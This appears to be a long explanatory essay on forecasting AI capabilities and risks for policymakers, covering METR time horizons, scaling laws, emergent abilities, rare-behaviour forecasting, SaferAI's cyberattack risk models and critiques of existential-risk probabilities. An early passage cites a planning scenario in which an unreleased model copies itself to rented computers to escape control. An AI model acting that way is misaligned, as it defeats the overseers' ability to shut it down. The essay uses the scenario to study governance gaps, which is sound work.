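Professional forecasters at a 1982 conference made the same kind of mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14%. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. That group's mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high, because the invasion gave the forecasters a reason to expect the suspension.

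AI scenarios contain many such reasons. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has about an 11% chance of happening. Readers who find every step convincing may think the ending is likely. The ending may be more probable than the whole story, since other routes could lead to it.

Defenders of scenarios reply that the detail is meant to help people think. *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction", describes how the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team made it long so that they could work things out step by step instead of relying on abstractions. Mengesha and colleagues imagine an unreleased model that copies itself to rented computers. An official can use that scenario to ask who would notice, which agency would take charge and whether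 it could legally order a shutdown. If nobody has the power to order one, the official has found a gap without needing to know how likely the escape is. Deciding whether to spend a lot of money closing the gap is harder, and does depend on that probability.

Leaving a scenario out creates the opposite problem, because a future that nobody describes gets no weight. If the hospitals had considered only a slowdown and a take-off, patching would have been cheaper in both. Mengesha and colleagues cite 15 official American planning scenarios, of which 12 concerned terrorism, so the resulting list of emergency measures also leaned towards terrorism. They propose fixing a few yes-or-no dimensions in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and including a scenario for every combination. This makes the choice of scenarios easier to inspect but does not remove the bias, because someone must still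 pick the dimensions, and the team took the more severe scenario whenever several fitted.

### Do scenarios improve judgment?

Few controlled experiments have tested scenario analysis, and their results are mixed. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker found that business students who worked with scenarios tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities. He suggested that the method uses one bias to offset another, because a vivid story makes a neglected future seem more likely and so reduces overconfidence in the expected one. Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ranges were too narrow, which is often the case.

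*Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2015) reports field experiments in which experts judged long-range investments. Seeing several scenarios did not make the experts less confident overall, but it led them to prefer more flexible investments. An AI regulator might similarly reserve laboratory time and train inspectors, which would be useful in several futures, before imposing a rule designed for one of them.

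In Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), after experts imagined many detailed futures for a country, they gave mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who usually forecast better than their colleagues, were the most affected. An official can guard against this by asking anyone who has just finished a scenario exercise to divide exactly 100% among the futures, including a share for "none of these".

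## Extrapolating from weaker systems and related tests

Base rates and scenarios make little use of how capable AI systems already are. People who test the systems think this neglects the best evidence. They argue that an ability no model has shown usually has measurable precursors. A model that can't yet break into a bank's network may already manage the shorter break-ins that security students practise on. If each new model handles longer ones than the last, an evaluator can fit a trend to the results and extend it to the bank break-in.

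### How METR measures a time horizon

METR built the best-known trend of this kind. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, rated the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, which puts a quick web search and a day of debugging on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times.
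2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results.
3. METR fits a curve to show how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's *time horizon*.
5. METR plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates. The slope gives the *doubling time*, which is how long it takes for the horizon to double.

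The curve in step 3 is logistic. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write it as

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and METR chooses α and β to fit the model's results. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β) minutes.

Each time a task doubles in length, the odds of success fall by the same factor. According to *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a quarter of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, so the odds roughly halve with each doubling. A model that succeeds on half of two-hour tasks therefore has about a 67% chance on a one-hour task and a 33% chance on a four-hour one.

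A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours. The agent is usually several times faster on tasks it can do. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR found that GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

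### One projection with different slopes

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

Suppose the official wants to know when a model will have an even chance of completing a software task that takes a person a month, or about 170 hours of work. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. The waiting time is

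doubling time × log₂(target ÷ current horizon)

and 170 hours is almost exactly five doublings from 320 minutes.

| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Five doublings | Projected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 980 days | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 655 days | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 445 days | February 2027 |

The first and last dates are almost 18 months apart, about as long as the whole period in the company's 5% estimate. The starting point is also uncertain. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. That range spans about two doublings, which would take 13 months at the slowest rate and six at the fastest. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% adds roughly two more doublings.

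The choice of years changes the estimated doubling time far more than errors in the human testers' times do, so timing the testers better would not settle which slope to use. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, although a consistent error could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. The recent trend is probably the better guide to next year because it reflects how companies now build models, but it is based on few models. It also depends on the choice of tasks. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days.

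Growth could also level off. METR does not fit a flattening curve, both because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the early data would produce very different estimates of where growth levels off.

### When the models outgrow the test

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the interval is so wide because METR estimates a model's ability by finding where it falls between tasks the model can do and tasks it can't, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest.

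On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon plot. The model's horizon for 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, close to what the median forecaster in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected for the end of the year. Nguyen and Fithian describe it as the last model on the original plot. When METR added the model, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so an official who projects the trend line to a month-long task is extending it more than tenfold beyond the last reliable measurement.

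Longer tasks would help but are expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. For its 2026 set, METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the others.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November and used longer, more open-ended tasks. Performance on tasks that a program can mark was still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of their attempts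 useful, but rated those by recent models well above those from a year earlier.

Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks is for AI and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They see no reason to assume that difficulty will rise steadily with length among tasks longer than today's. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) objects more broadly that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer, so the shape of a trend partly depends on the choice of scale.

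### Predicting a model from other models

Forecasters can also extrapolate from the resources that go into a model. As developers increase *training compute*, the amount of calculation used to build a model, the model's average error in predicting text (its *loss*) falls along a smooth curve called a scaling law. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with no more than a ten-thousandth of the compute. But loss is only indirectly related to what a model can do, which is what an official cares about.

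In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto tried to predict how models would do on harder tests. Instead of training new models, they collected the test scores of about 100 existing ones. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on others, so a few numbers could summarise most of the differences between models. Within each family of models, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, although some families used compute more efficiently than others. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to scores on each harder test. This let them predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its results on simpler tests and from weaker models' results as agents.

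Leading companies now rarely disclose compute, so researchers have looked for substitutes. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) uses a model's release date to predict its rating in head-to-head comparisons by users, then uses that rating to predict its scores on tests of programming, hacking and AI research. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the index can draw on more evidence than METR's time horizon but is harder to interpret.

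The links between these measures may not last. In late 2026 OpenAI's data on how well its models predict text departed from the earlier trend, but Epoch's index and a similar one did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. If so, a forecaster who used only the text-prediction data would have announced a jump in ability that the broader tests did not show.

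### Do abilities appear suddenly?

All these methods assume that progress is smooth enough to project. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected cases where it did not seem to be. For example, small models got almost every arithmetic problem wrong, and making them several times larger hardly helped, but beyond a certain size accuracy rose sharply. They called such abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

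Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates the jump. More than 92% of the apparent cases in one large collection of tests came from two rules that give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get them all right. If its chance of getting each step right is p, and the steps are independent, its chance of finishing is p²⁰:

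| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Progress can look sudden when evaluators count only finished tasks, even if scoring each step would show steady improvement. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the correct one, most of the sudden jump disappeared.

Later research supports part of each side. Du, Zeng and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), found that on some tests, models did no better than chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with scoring that gave partial credit. Snell, Wallace and colleagues found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) that extra training on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. In some cases they could use this to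 predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times the compute. But Lourie, Hu and Cho found in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) that scores followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they examined.

The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to an official, because an attacker who gets 19 of 20 steps right may have achieved nothing. The per-step score is useful as a warning. If a model's success rate on each step rose from 80% to 90%, an official would have reason to act even though the model still failed at seven tasks out of eight. This works only if the evaluator knows the steps and can test them separately.

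### Rare behaviour among billions of requests

Even a finished model may do something so rarely that no test of practical size would reveal it. Suppose a company sends its model 1,000 test requests and gets no dangerous answers. The true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At ten million requests a day, that rate would produce about 30,000 dangerous answers.

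*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from a small test by measuring how likely each request was to produce the behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so testers can calculate the chance of a particular dangerous answer without waiting for the model to give it. That chance is negligible for most requests, and testers use the few highest chances to estimate how quickly the danger grows as more people use the model.

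Testers can project from the few riskiest requests using *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate floods higher than any on record. According to the theory, the far ends of many different distributions have similar shapes. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the riskiest requests, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a roughly straight line as the score rises, and testers can extend that line.

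For instance, suppose the riskiest of 1,000 requests has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing the dangerous answer, and the tenth riskiest has a 1 in 100 million chance. The line through these two points halves the number of zeros in the odds with each tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests should then have a 1 in 100 chance, the riskiest of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance, and the riskiest of a million about a 1 in 3 chance. A real analysis would fit the line to more than two points. Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could work for up to a thousand times as many requests as they had tested.

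The calculation assumes that real requests resemble the test requests. That may be true for ordinary users, but it isn't for an attacker who keeps rewording a request until something works. The tester also has to decide in advance which behaviour to look for.

### From a test score to the world

A date projected from test results estimates when a system will reach a certain score, which may differ from when it can do comparable real work. METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic marking, and expects time horizons in different fields to differ by several orders of magnitude.

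Companies have begun to publish results on how well AI does their own work, as OpenAI did in *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running its models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) found that time horizons at 80% success estimated from Epoch's index were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

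A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the gap stayed that wide, AI's performance on real work would trail its test performance by 15 months to almost three years, depending on the doubling time. The true gap could be much smaller, because Naam's comparison converts one measure into another and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Even so, the projection's February 2027 date is not a reliable guide to when AI will start doing month-long jobs. How much harm would follow is a separate question.

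Some abilities have no trend to project. If every model so far has scored zero on a test, an S-shaped curve that starts to rise next year fits the data as well as one that starts to rise in 2050. An evaluator can sometimes break the test into easier parts on which models score above zero, as with the 20 steps. But this doesn't help with an ability that nobody thought to test, and a model could acquire such an ability without changing any existing trend.

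## Breaking a risk into steps and estimating each one

Risk modellers try to estimate how much harm to expect from an AI capability by listing the steps that lead from the capability to the harm, putting a number on each step and combining the numbers. Officials could not work this out from a forecast of the system's test scores, even a perfect one. Modellers argue that nobody can sensibly judge the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe as a whole, but that people often know something about its parts. Writing the numbers down also makes it harder to dismiss small setbacks one at a time, or to forget that a chain of steps can be unlikely even when each step is likely.

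### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US government wanted to know how likely a nuclear power plant was to have a meltdown. No large commercial reactor had had one, but engineers had records of how often pumps, valves and generators broke. The Reactor Safety Study, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used such records to estimate the chance of a meltdown. Jackson and colleagues call it the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophe in a complex system.

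An *event tree* runs forward from something going wrong. Suppose a pipe in an imaginary plant bursts once in 1,000 years. There is a 1% chance that the emergency cooling then fails, and if it does, a 10% chance that the building around the reactor leaks. Radiation escapes through this route once in a million years:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

A *fault tree* works backward from a failure to its causes, and engineers can use one to calculate the 1%. Suppose the cooling fails if the power goes out, which has a 0.75% chance, or if both pumps break. Each pump has a 5% chance of breaking, so if they break independently, the chance that both do is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Adding the chance of a power failure gives about 1%.

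The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Critics thought the data could not support such an exact figure. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis supported the method but concluded that the study greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

Two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The study had ranked small leaks and human mistakes above the huge pipe break that designers worried about most, so it was right about where the danger lay. Its overall estimate of the risk looks less accurate. American power reactors had run for a combined total of fewer than 500 years, and at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the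 chance of a meltdown in that time was under 2.5%.

Nuclear regulators now use such estimates widely, but they also have fixed rules that a plant must meet no matter how unlikely an accident seems. Touzet and colleagues found the same combination in aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. They think AI developers cannot yet offer equivalent guarantees, because too little is known about how the models work inside.

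### SaferAI's six steps

Murray and colleagues, of the research group SaferAI, have adapted this approach to AI. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a few representative scenarios.
2. Split each one into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers who have no AI.
4. Pick an indicator of AI capability, such as a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI model that reached a given level on the benchmark.
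6. Combine the answers by simulation.

For cyberattacks, a scenario consists of a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The categories that Murray and colleagues considered could produce 560 combinations. They kept a handful that were realistic, mostly common in the past, and likely to change with AI. For each scenario,

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

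Suppose 100 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim €500,000. The yearly loss is €20 million. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 25%, the chance of success by half (to 3%) and the damage per success by 20%. No single change exceeds 50%, but together they raise the yearly loss to €54 million, 2.7 times as much.

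Modellers usually split the chance of success further, into the stages of an attack. If every stage must work, the modellers multiply the probabilities. If either of two independent routes would be enough, with chances of success p and q, the combined chance is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q).

Estimates for the case without AI come from past incidents and published statistics, and a specialist reviews them. Murray and colleagues tested one reviewer by secretly falsifying three of twelve probabilities and the reasons for them, and the reviewer objected to all three. This result is reassuring about large errors, but it comes from only one person. The data are also much worse than an engineer's records of broken pumps, because criminals don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet.

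A trial that compares people working with and without AI would be a better indicator than a benchmark, but trials are expensive, and their results apply to one model and soon go out of date. The team therefore uses benchmarks. It asks experts to imagine a model that solves tasks up to a certain difficulty more than nine times in ten. The experts give estimates for about five levels of difficulty, following the IDEA protocol. Their estimates form a curve that an official can read at a level no AI system has yet reached.

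The last step is a *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a spread of possible totals. Each run uses only one expert's answers, so if an expert gave high risk estimates for every stage, they aren't mixed with another expert's lower ones.

Multiplying the experts' best guesses would be simpler, but it can underestimate the expected loss by more than half. Suppose each of the four quantities is equally likely to be half or double its best guess. Each then averages 1.25 times its best guess, so the expected loss is 1.25⁴, or about 2.4, times the product of the best guesses. In one run out of 16, all four quantities are double their best guesses and the total is 16 times as high.

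### A pilot with one benchmark

Some of the same researchers had already tried the fifth step on its own. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack on a large company, in which a criminal group tries to create the malicious software it needs. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success at 25% without AI.

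The experts looked at five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The fastest human team had taken seven minutes on the easiest and five and a half hours on the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task were the hardest their AI model could solve.

Of the 20 people invited, seven answered throughout, and the researchers later dropped two of them for misunderstanding the question. The experts worked in two groups and had 15 minutes per task. For the easiest task, every final answer was between 25.5% and 30%. For the hardest, the three remaining members of one group said 70%, 70% and 75%, and the two in the other group both said 38%. The average of these five answers, 58%, is not close to any of them.

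The first group thought many criminals have limited technical skill and would gain a lot from such a model. The second thought that the exercises were isolated puzzles, that real operations are messier, and that few people know how to get the most out of an AI model. Members of each group talked only to each other, so the discussions may have widened the gap. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimates with each harder task.

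Five people in a two-hour workshop could not establish the right number, but they showed that the dispute was about what the model's abilities meant for a real attack. All five had been told what those abilities were. The researchers concluded that more exercises of this kind would not help and recommended trials with people instead.

### Nine models of AI-aided cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* applies all six steps to nine kinds of attack, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. It estimates the yearly damage from each kind of attack without AI, with the best AI available in late 2025, and with a hypothetical system that could solve every task on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

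Expected damage was higher with late-2025 AI than without AI in seven of the nine models, and higher still with the hypothetical system. Amateur email fraud had the largest proportional increase with late-2025 AI. No single quantity explained the increases across the nine models, though the number of attempts per attacker was never the main factor. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse.

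The two exceptions were espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies (ransomware locks up a victim's files until the victim pays). In both, the expected damage fell when attackers got AI. One reason was an assumption that the tools of 2025 would sometimes mislead or slow down skilled attackers. The other was a side effect of how the ranges turn into averages. For quantities such as the number of attacks, the team calculates

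average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6

Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attacks, with a range from 2 to 100. The weighted average is (2 + 4 × 10 + 100)/6, or about 24. If the best guess with AI is 12 attacks, with a range from 8 to 16, the weighted average is (8 + 4 × 12 + 16)/6, or 12. The best guess has risen by a fifth, but the average has halved because the second range is much narrower. An official who saw only the averages might conclude that AI reduces ransomware attacks on large companies.

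Human experts estimated only one of the nine risk models, which covers ransomware attacks on small businesses. AI models acting as experts estimated that one and the other eight. For ransomware, the humans expected a much larger increase in damage than the AI models did, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimated increases for the other eight may therefore be far too low, unless the humans were wrong. For now, the team suggests using the estimates to compare risks and set priorities, and advises against using the exact numbers in decisions.

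The late-2025 estimates are also out of date. The European Systemic Risk Board has warned about the hacking skills of the leading 2026 models, so the estimates for the hypothetical system may now be more relevant.

### When steps succeed or fail together

Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they always succeed or fail together, it is 50%. Even if an expert estimates every step correctly, the overall chance could still vary by a factor of 16, depending on how the steps are related.

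AI makes this problem worse, because a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others too. The truth is likely to lie between the extremes. For example, imagine that half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average chance at each step is still 50%, but the chance of completing all five is

½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

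The modeller can get the right answer by asking experts for the chance of each step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*. An attacker who has passed the first step is probably one of the skilled ones, so the correct answers are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. Multiplying them gives 30% again. SaferAI words its questions this way, so its multiplication does not assume that the steps are independent. But an expert who forgets the condition and answers 50% every time will bring the total back down to 3%.

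Murray and colleagues leave some connections out of their models. For example, they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although an easier crime would presumably attract more criminals.

A *Bayesian network* is a diagram that shows such connections. Each uncertain fact is a point, and arrows run from causes to effects. Every point has a table giving its probability for each combination of its causes. In the example, an arrow would run from the attacker's skill to each of the five steps. If the attacker passes the first step, the network raises the probability that the attacker is skilled from 50% to 90% and updates the probabilities of the later steps.

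SaferAI's models are simple Bayesian networks in which each step depends only on the one before it and on a benchmark score. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes richer networks that focus less on the details of a single attack and more on the causes that together determine whether a threat crosses a risk threshold, including how good the defences are. A regulator could attach an action to the threshold, such as an audit or a pause in the AI model's release.

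Each yes-or-no cause added to a point in the network doubles the number of probabilities someone has to estimate for it, unless the modeller finds a shortcut. A point with ten such causes needs 2¹⁰ = 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they have trouble representing attackers and defenders who react to each other.

Accounting for a few shared causes may provide most of the benefit. Murray and colleagues expect under-elicitation to matter most, because it would make every estimate based on the test too low.

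### Routes that nobody included

Jackson and colleagues describe a workshop at which 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance discussed the problems with these methods. One complaint was that a set of scenarios covers only part of the danger, so their total is a lower bound on the risk. The SaferAI models assign zero probability to attackers succeeding by any route outside the diagram, and the choice of scenarios favours attacks that were already common. Loss of control over an AI system has hardly any past cases from which to choose scenarios.

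An official can still act on a lower bound. If the scenarios in the model already add up to more damage than the law allows, adding others can only raise the total. But if they add up to less, the official can't conclude that the AI system is safe. A lower bound can also help with choosing between defences, provided the missing scenarios would not change how the defences rank.

However, the total is a lower bound only if the estimates inside the model are not too high, and some may be. The nine cyber models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, with no safeguards, and that defenders don't improve their methods in response. Both assumptions raise the estimated damage, and nobody knows whether they raise it by more than the missing routes lower it.

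### Are many guesses better than one?

Some critics would rather show security experts a new AI system, tell them everything known about it, and ask directly how much damage it will cause. These critics doubt that experts can estimate the chance of success at each stage of an attack any better than they can estimate the total damage.

Murray and colleagues accept part of this argument. An expert who judges a whole stage uses an intuitive sense of all the ways it could happen, and some of that knowledge is lost when the modeller splits the stage into parts. Experts may also imagine different methods for different parts, so that the combined estimate is for an attack that could never happen. Several workshop participants doubted that more detail was worthwhile with such poor data, because it can make a guess look precise.

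Whether splitting helps depends on how large the errors are and how much they cancel out. Suppose experts are typically wrong by a factor of two about each of the four quantities in the yearly-harm formula. If the errors are independent, they will tend to partly cancel, and the total will typically be wrong by a factor of four. If they all go in the same direction, the total will be wrong by a factor of 16. In either case, experts who could judge the total directly to within a factor of three would do better than the model. They might manage that for a familiar crime. That seems less likely for an attack that has never happened, though a model of such an attack will also contain larger errors.

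The modellers have a better argument, which is that estimating each step shows where experts disagree. If the pilot had asked only for total damage, the researchers would have learned that the experts disagreed, but might not have learned that they disagreed about the meaning of a hacking exercise. An official can get the benefits of both methods by asking each expert for the total first and the parts afterwards. If an expert's parts multiply to a hundred times their total, at least one of the answers needs rechecking.

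### Checking a model of something that has not happened

Nobody can check a model of an AI-assisted catastrophe against past cases, the way insurers check a model of flood damage against records of past floods. Waiting for a catastrophe to test the model would defeat its purpose. Even for ordinary cybercrime, public databases of software flaws and attacks rarely record whether AI played a part. AI systems and criminal methods are both changing, so it is hard to say which change caused a rise in attacks.

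Workshop participants suggested some partial remedies for this problem but did not solve it. One is *sensitivity analysis*, which means changing an input to see how much the result changes. In the example where AI raised yearly losses to €54 million, the total lies between €36 million and €72 million if experts agree that between 2% and 4% of attempts succeed. But if they think the damage per success could be anywhere from €100,000 to €5 million, the total could be as low as €9 million or as high as €450 million. The official should therefore pay for better data on damage before paying for another test of hacking skill.

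Sensitivity analysis can also show that a conclusion changes completely within the plausible range of the inputs, in which case nobody should rely on that conclusion. The analysis can't find a route missing from the diagram or show that the diagram is right. Comparing two models has a similar weakness, since a shared mistake can make their results match.

Participants also wanted modellers to keep a list of their assumptions, with the evidence for each, and to revise a model when an assumption fails. A much stronger AI system or a new kind of attack would be a reason to revise the model before its next scheduled review.

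*Partial validation* means testing one part of a model against reality. Researchers could give half of a group of novices an AI system, set everyone the same harmless security exercise, and compare the results with the model's predictions. A realistic enough exercise might show which of the pilot's figures, 38% or 70%, was closer for the stage being tested, but it would not show how many criminals would try. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions before such trials so that they cannot change them afterwards.

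The modellers also used one of their models to predict that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out substantially more attacks of a particular type, enough for security companies to notice. The modellers will have to look for the mistake if the companies see no rise, and someone will have to work out how much of any rise was due to AI.

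## The case against using these probabilities in policy

Modellers can test parts of a risk model, but not its estimate of a catastrophe that has not happened. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on such estimates. They consider the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and say that no existing figure justifies limiting what people may do.

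Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to these forecasts as research, and think companies may find them useful. They also support forecasting clearer, nearer-term milestones, such as a model's score on a test. Their argument is therefore weaker against the 5% chance that a company builds a dangerous model within 18 months than against any probability given for the disaster that might follow.

### How a forecaster could convince a sceptic

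Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways a forecaster can convince someone who doubts a probability: count similar past cases, deduce the probability from a trusted theory, or ask the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgment.

Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk by counting accidents among similar drivers, who form the reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone always has to choose the reference class, even for cars, but they think extinction by AI is too unlike any past event for this method to work. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. We can't infer from these cases whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is most of what a forecaster needs to know.

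Astronomers can use theory to estimate the danger from asteroids larger than any they have seen hit the Earth. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from these how often large ones should occur. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. No accepted theory supports similar estimates for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments respond.

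The remaining basis for these probabilities is personal judgment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds about the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less. Few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer.

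Some of the spread may come from people answering different questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that estimates can differ because they assume different safeguards or levels of AI autonomy. But closer agreement would not necessarily be more convincing. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 language models a question from a survey of AI researchers. The researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%, while 90% of the models' answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

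A forecaster's good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at estimating the risk of extinction. It is also hard to tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with chances spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take something like a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores who was better.

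The trillion figure is too high. If both forecasters answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly a thousand questions would be enough if they were all about events with less than a 1% chance. But nobody has a thousand questions with known answers that resemble human extinction, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that we can't tell from the forecasters' records whom to trust.

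### Why a government owes people reasons

A company must obey a ban on releasing its model even if it doubts the forecast behind the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to a principle of liberal democracy, that the state should not restrict freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". If a government bans open-weight models because experts put the risk at 3%, officials can't give the researchers and small companies that rely on those models the explanation of that figure they would need to justify the ban.

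This argument holds even if the 3% is correct or too low, because it concerns what a government can show to the people it restricts.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the figures are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge that there are also reasons to think the figures are too low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants a restriction.

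### What Narayanan and Kapoor would do instead

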